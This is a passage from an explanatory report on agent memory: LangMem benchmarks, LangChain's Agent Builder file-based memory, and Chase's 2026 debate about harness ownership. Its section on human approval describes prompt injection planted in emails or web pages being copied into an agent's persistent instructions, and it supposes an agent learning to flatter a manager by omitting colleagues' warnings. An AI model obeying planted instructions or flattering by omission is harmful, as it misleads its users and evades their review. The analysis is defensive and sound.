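| Simple search of the original text | 61.0 at best | 68.3 | 57.3 |
| Whole conversation | 72.9 | 88.8 | Not tested |

For *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) wrote 56 short histories in which something challenges an established fact. The challenge is either a valid correction, which the system should accept, or a rumor or an assistant's mistake, which it should reject. LangMem did about equally well on both, scoring 63.4 percent when it should have updated the fact and 67.0 percent when it should have kept it.

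LangMem and Graphiti, the software behind the memory service Zep, had similar totals but opposite strengths. LangMem gave the current value 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.1 percent for Graphiti, and the previous value 67.9 percent of the time, compared with 96.4 percent. In the launch example, LangMem would be the better choice for finding out who leads the ML team now, and Graphiti for finding out who led it before. Ding and Wu attribute LangMem's pattern to aggressive merging of memories, which loses history.

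Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested LangMem on facts that change, such as which team a cyclist rides for. He gave it successive values for 150 real facts and then asked for the current ones. When Qwen2.5 14B managed the memories, 83.3 percent of the answers were right. With GLM-4.6, a larger model, this fell to 61.3 percent. GLM-4.6 tended to combine old and new values into a short history, and the model answering the questions (Qwen2.5 both times) often picked the wrong one. Some users might want a history, but the answering model then has to work out which value is current.

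LangMem's scores dropped to 60.0 percent with Qwen2.5 and 41.3 percent with GLM-4.6 when later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. This is probably because the system more often failed to recognize that two statements were about the same person.

Murshed also found a simple alternative to updating. In a larger test without LangMem, the program kept every version of each fact and retrieved them by similarity. Showing Qwen2.5 the year of each statement raised its accuracy from 55.8 to 95.9 percent. This method depends on reliable dates, but LangGraph's store records when a program created or changed a memory, which isn't necessarily when the fact became true.

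LangMem did poorly in *MobileMem* (2026), a test based on a year of mobile-phone experiences. It scored below Mem0 on most measures with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, and used about twice as many tokens to build its memories. Together, the tests show that LangMem's results depend heavily on the questions and on the model that writes the memories, but they don't establish a general ranking of LangMem and Mem0.

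### Recall and useful work

These tests mainly measure factual recall, but an agent also has to recognize when a memory matters and act on it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo fell to between 40 and 60 percent on MemoryArena, which uses tasks such as web navigation and planning, where later steps depend on what the agent learned earlier. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) criticizes the papers introducing MemGPT, Mem0, Zep and A-MEM because none of them measured how much memory helped agents complete tasks for a given cost.

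Recall tests also leave out much of what is distinctive about LangMem, including its prompt optimizer. They compare products rather than comparing tailored memory with generic memory. A direct test of Chase's argument would run the same agent on the same job twice, once with a schema written for that job and once with LangMem's default memories.

### Releases and downloads

Version 0.0.30, released on 27 October 2025, was still the latest on PyPI in mid-November 2026. The library had about 636,000 downloads in the 30 days to mid-July 2026, and 5.6 million in total, according to pepy.tech's *langmem* page. Automated systems that repeatedly reinstall the same software can inflate such figures. Version 0.0.27 accounted for more than a fifth of downloads over the preceding quarter, which suggests that many projects were set to install an older release.

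A year without a release doesn't prove that LangChain has abandoned the library. The library's PyPI page, unlike the old alpha's, has no notice that the software is unmaintained. There is little evidence of continuing work, though. SourcePulse's *langmem by langchain-ai* page shows a code change within the previous week, but the snapshot probably dates from autumn 2025, around the time of the last release.

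## Memory as files and as part of the harness: Chase's position in 2026

LangMem gives developers separate functions for extracting, updating and searching memories. LangSmith Agent Builder, which LangChain launched in January 2026, is simpler because its agents keep what they learn in text files and edit those files themselves.

Agent Builder is a hosted product for people who don't write code. A user describes a job, such as handling email, in ordinary language and gets an agent that does it. The product runs on Deep Agents, LangChain's open-source harness. A harness is the code, instructions and tools around a model that make it work as an agent. Deep Agents includes a planning tool, a file system and a way to hand work to helper agents, and it summarizes conversations that grow too long.

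Chase (2026), in *How we built Agent Builder’s memory system*, admitted that memory was not an obvious priority, since most AI products launch without it and adding it later hasn't transformed them. He thought Agent Builder was different because each agent does the same job repeatedly, so a lesson from one session usually applies to the next. In a podcast interview the same month, Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, he said he didn't use ChatGPT's memory much because he asks it about software, food and trips, and rarely repeats himself.

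In 2024 Chase wanted developers to decide what each application should remember. In Agent Builder, LangChain instead sets the memory format for everyone, and most of the content comes from users' corrections.

### A database that looks like a folder

LangChain stores the files in Postgres, an ordinary database, because a database is easier to run than a real file system. It presents them to the agent as a folder. Models have become good at working with files, so the agent needs no special memory tools. The agent edits the files in the hot path, while it is running. At launch, it could search them by name or exact text, but not by meaning.

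Chase matched the files to CoALA's types of memory:

| File | Contents | Type, according to Chase |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | The agent's core instructions | Procedural |
| `tools.json` | The outside tools the agent may use | Procedural |
| Skills | Specialized instructions for particular tasks | Semantic |
| Other files | Any knowledge the user or agent saves | Semantic |

LangChain's internal recruiting agent has three of these other files, each a job description. The agent has updated them as staff worked with it on their searches.

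Classifying skills as semantic memory is debatable. A skill that explains how to write up a customer meeting is a set of rules, not a fact. Chase may have been thinking of how agents use skills, since an agent opens one only when a task requires it, much as it would look something up. But LangChain had to stop agents from writing too much to `AGENTS.md` and too little to skills, which suggests that much of the material could go in either. The label would matter if a developer protected only procedural memory from careless edits, because skills would then be unprotected.

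Agent Builder had no episodic memory at launch. Chase thought it less important for these agents than the other two types, which is surprising, since his 2024 essay favored past examples for familiar tasks with a right answer. He planned to add it by letting the agent open old conversations as files, so the agent would have to search for a useful example itself.

### How corrections become instructions

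Chase illustrated the system with an agent whose only instruction is to summarize meeting notes. In the first week it writes paragraphs, and the user asks for bullet points. The agent adds this preference to `AGENTS.md`. In the second week it uses bullet points without a reminder. The user asks for a separate list of action items at the end, and the agent saves that preference too.

By the third month, the file might have rules for four kinds of meeting, though the user has never edited it by hand. For instance, notes on engineering meetings should highlight technical decisions, and notes on customer meetings should leave out sensitive information. The file might also list colleagues and what to focus on for each.

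This is an invented example, so it shows what LangChain intends, not how well the product works. It does make a good case for convenience, because people often discover what they want only when they see a result they don't like. Chase said in the interview that developers have to revise an agent's instructions far more often than ordinary code, and that memory can do some of this work.

One weakness of the example is that the file of instructions also contains facts, such as that Sarah Chen leads engineering, which can go out of date just as the memory about Alice did in LangMem's launch example. Another is that the file lists all its rules in the same way, though some matter more than others. If the agent loses the rule about bullet points, it will annoy the user, but if it loses the one about sensitive information, it might reveal a customer's secrets.

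### Adding rules without generalizing

Prompting was the hardest part of building the system. One person on the small team worked full time on the instructions that tell agents how to use memory. Agents failed to save things they should have, saved things they shouldn't have, and put material in the wrong file. They also sometimes produced files in an invalid format, so LangChain added a check that returns formatting errors to the model instead of saving the file. The check can catch a badly formatted list of tools, but not a valid list that includes the wrong tool.

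Agents were fairly good at adding specific rules, but bad at noticing when several rules should be combined into one. Chase's email assistant began listing individual vendors whose sales emails it should ignore, instead of adding one rule to ignore all unsolicited sales emails. He found it useful to tell an agent to condense its memory, or to reflect at the end of a session on anything it had missed, though both remedies depend on the user noticing the problem.

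If the general rule is too broad, the assistant ignores a message Chase wanted, and he may never find out. This mistake is harder to notice than a vendor list that is too short, because Chase sees the unwanted email that gets through.

Memory that only grows can also be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. But condensing memory can lose detail, as when LangMem's prompt optimizer dropped an agent's expertise in planetary science. Repeated condensing could also make the instructions drift, because each version starts from the last one, including its mistakes.

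One remedy is to link each memory to its source. In an October 2026 LangChain post, *How to build evidence-grounded agent memory with OpenWiki and Graphs*, Eugene Liu describes OpenWiki, a tool that compiles documents into linked pages and records which of their lines support each claim. When those lines change, the tool flags the claim and a model checks it again.

Liu tested the tool on 111 invented insurance documents. On 50 questions that required connecting several sources, an agent with the wiki was about five times as accurate as one that used keyword search. On 80 simple lookups, the agent without the wiki was faster and just as accurate. The test didn't cover users' corrections, but the same idea could help there. In Chase's meeting example, `AGENTS.md` doesn't record which conversation led to each rule, so someone reviewing a condensed version can't easily check it against what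 the user asked for.

### Human approval and its limits

By default, a user has to approve every change that an Agent Builder agent makes to its memory. Chase said this was largely a defense against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An injected instruction normally affects one session, but if the agent copies it into `AGENTS.md`, it can affect every later session. Users who are less worried can turn approval off, a setting Chase called "yolo mode".

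Approval should stop edits that look strange. It will probably be less effective against a harmful edit that resembles an ordinary preference, especially if the user has already approved dozens of harmless formatting rules. It also doesn't prevent planted text from influencing the agent during the session in which the agent reads it.

Chase's plans could make changes to memory harder to review. He wanted to add a process that runs about once a day, reads all recent conversations and updates the agent's memory. This might produce the general rules that agents miss while working. But the user would have to judge a batch of changes drawn from many conversations, instead of one change that follows directly from something they just said. In the interview, he said it was still a question how agents could change themselves safely and in ways users would accept.

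Sumers and colleagues saw dangers in agents that rewrite themselves, including bugs and subverted intentions. User approval is better at catching subverted intentions than bugs, because a user can tell whether a new rule matches what they meant, but not whether the agent will work better with it.

Some of the rewritten prompts that Maniar and Fu-Hinthorn tested did worse than the originals, so Agent Builder's agents won't necessarily improve with every correction. Rerunning some old tasks after each important change and comparing the results would be more reliable.

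User approval does not prevent errors that come from the user. Suppose a manager tells the meeting agent that its summaries are too negative. The agent saves a rule to be more positive, and the manager approves it. The memory system has worked as designed, but the agent has learned to flatter the manager and starts leaving colleagues' warnings out of the notes.

### Three places to learn

In April, Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, set memory within a wider account of how agents improve. He distinguished three layers:

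- **The model.** Developers can train it further, which changes its weights. A model that learns new tasks this way tends to get worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.
- **The harness.** Developers can run the agent on a set of tasks, save the logs, and have a coding agent study them and suggest changes to the harness's code.
- **The context.** This consists of instructions, skills and tools that configure the harness from outside. Chase noted that people also call it memory.

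In the coding agent Claude Code, for example, the model is one of Anthropic's Claude models, Claude Code is the harness, and a user's `CLAUDE.md` file is part of the context. Companies usually change the model or harness for everyone who uses an agent, but context can differ for each user, team or organization. One user's preference for bullet points therefore belongs in the context, while a fault that affects all users should probably be fixed in the harness.

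Chase argued that all three kinds of learning can draw on traces, the full records of what an agent did. In a later talk, Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, he demonstrated LangSmith Engine, an agent that looks for problems in traces and proposes changes to prompts and code. He said it was good at finding small, specific errors but didn't find bigger problems with an agent's direction. His email assistant had a similar weakness when it listed vendors one by one.

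He also said that users don't really click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although a thumbs-up had triggered the memory in his March 2024 demonstration. He advised designers to collect feedback less explicitly. For example, an email assistant could compare its draft with the message the user sent.

### Who controls an agent's memory?

In *Your harness, your memory*, published six days after the post on learning, Chase (2026) argued that memory can't yet be separated from the harness. The harness determines what the model reads, including memory. A company that uses a closed harness therefore gives up control of its agent's memory.

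Chase drew on an argument by Sarah Wooders, a co-creator of MemGPT and chief technology officer of Letta, the company that grew out of it. In a post on Letta's website, she argues that memory is part of the harness, and compares plugging it in to plugging driving into a car. The harness determines how the agent sees its instruction files, whether it may edit them, and what survives when a long conversation is summarized. A separate service can search old records, but Wooders considers this a small part of memory. Her post ends by promoting Letta's harness.

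Chase described three degrees of lock-in. The mildest occurs when a provider such as OpenAI stores a conversation on its servers, so that a developer can't continue it with another company's model. It is worse when a closed harness saves files that only that harness can interpret. In the worst case, the provider runs the whole harness and also keeps the long-term memory. Chase put Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents in this group.

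To show how much memory matters, Chase described losing his email assistant, which ran on Fleet, LangChain's no-code platform. It was accidentally deleted, and the replacement he made from the same template was much worse, because he had to teach it his preferences and tone again. In the January interview he had told a similar story about moving an earlier assistant to Agent Builder without its memories.

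Both stories suggest that memory is valuable, though they come from one user and include no measurements. They are weaker evidence against closed harnesses, since Fleet belongs to Chase's own company. An open harness wouldn't have restored the assistant, but a separate copy of its memory might have.

Chase's view that memory is inseparable from the harness also fits awkwardly with his other posts. In January he said that Agent Builder's files were easy to move to other harnesses, including Claude Code, if they followed the same conventions. On 5 April he described context as outside the harness. These statements are compatible with his view if the files can move but their effect depends on how the new harness loads and updates them. That is a clearer argument for open formats than for treating memory as inseparable from the harness.

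In 2025 LangChain offered LangMem as a library for adding memory to an agent, with core functions that would work in any agent framework. In 2026 Chase instead advised developers to choose the harness with memory in mind. The emphasis had changed, but LangMem doesn't contradict his later argument outright, because the developer's own code still has to pass the library's output to the model. Chase also allowed that separate memory systems might make sense once the industry had settled on good practices.

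### Replies from makers of separate memory

Companies that sell memory services disagreed that harnesses should handle all memory. Vectorize's *The Missing Layer in Every Agent Harness* (2026) argues that a harness can reread a file every morning but can't build up an understanding from its work. Mem0 accepts that most harnesses keep track of a single session well, but says they need a dedicated memory layer when an agent resumes work days or weeks later. Nunchi AI replied to Chase directly, citing his deleted assistant as evidence that developers should store memory outside the harness, because they change harnesses every few months and the memory should outlast each one.

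Hendrickson gives the most detailed reply in *Your agent harness owns context, not truth*. He agrees with Wooders that the harness should manage what the model sees during a session. But he works with Cursor, Claude Code, ChatGPT and his own scripts, and each stores different information. Better memory inside each tool wouldn't make that information consistent. He wants facts that last beyond a session to be kept in a store that all the tools share, and he is building one called Neotoma.

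A shared store is useful only if agents consult it, and a model may fail to. Vectorize's memory product addresses this with hooks, which are pieces of code that a harness runs at set moments, such as when a session starts. Hooks can save and retrieve memories without the model having to decide to. However, Hendrickson notes that ChatGPT didn't offer them. Separate storage is possible, as he argues, but how well it works depends partly on the harness, as Wooders argues.

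Anthropic's products also complicate Chase's account. Twelve days after his post, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announced that the service would store memories as files that developers could export and manage. The change addresses much of his complaint that customers can't see or own their memory, although an exported file might work differently in another harness. Anthropic had already described a memory tool in September 2025 that keeps its files in the developer's storage.

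There is also a case for letting a provider run the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which appeared shortly before Chase's post, points out that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, which go out of date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic added context resets to its harness. A company with its own harness has to find out for itself when a newer model no longer needs such a fix.

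### LangChain's own interest

Chase ended his post on ownership by recommending Deep Agents, which is open source, works with models from different companies and lets developers choose their own database. A listing on Plushcap shows that LangChain had announced Deep Agents Deploy, "an open alternative to Claude Managed Agents", two days before the post, so he was criticizing a direct competitor.

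LangChain can profit from this argument without charging for the harness. The company earns its revenue from LangSmith, which collects and analyzes traces (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*). If every kind of learning draws on traces, as Chase says, a customer who keeps them in LangSmith depends on LangChain for the data behind its agents' memory.

The blogger Gaurav Ramesh makes a related objection. A developer who uses Deep Agents can change models easily but still relies on LangChain and LangGraph, which the same company controls. The code is open, so this lock-in is milder than the kind Chase warned about, but moving to another harness would still take work.

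LangChain has also moved closer to the kind of service Chase criticized. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026), in August the company introduced Managed Deep Agents, a service that runs the infrastructure for its customers. The main difference from Anthropic's service is that customers could run the same open-source harness themselves.

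Chase returned to memory on 2 November in LangChain's *New context engineering challenges in late 2026*. He now divided a memory system into a data structure, often just a few files, and an "intelligence layer", usually a simple agent, that decides what to save. He considered the second part much harder. Agents still tend to remember either nothing or far too much detail, and he called what to remember, and when, an open problem. This division makes separate storage look more practical than his April post did, since simple files are easy to move. The agent that fills them is harder to replace, and neither LangChain nor its competitors have a general solution for deciding what to save.
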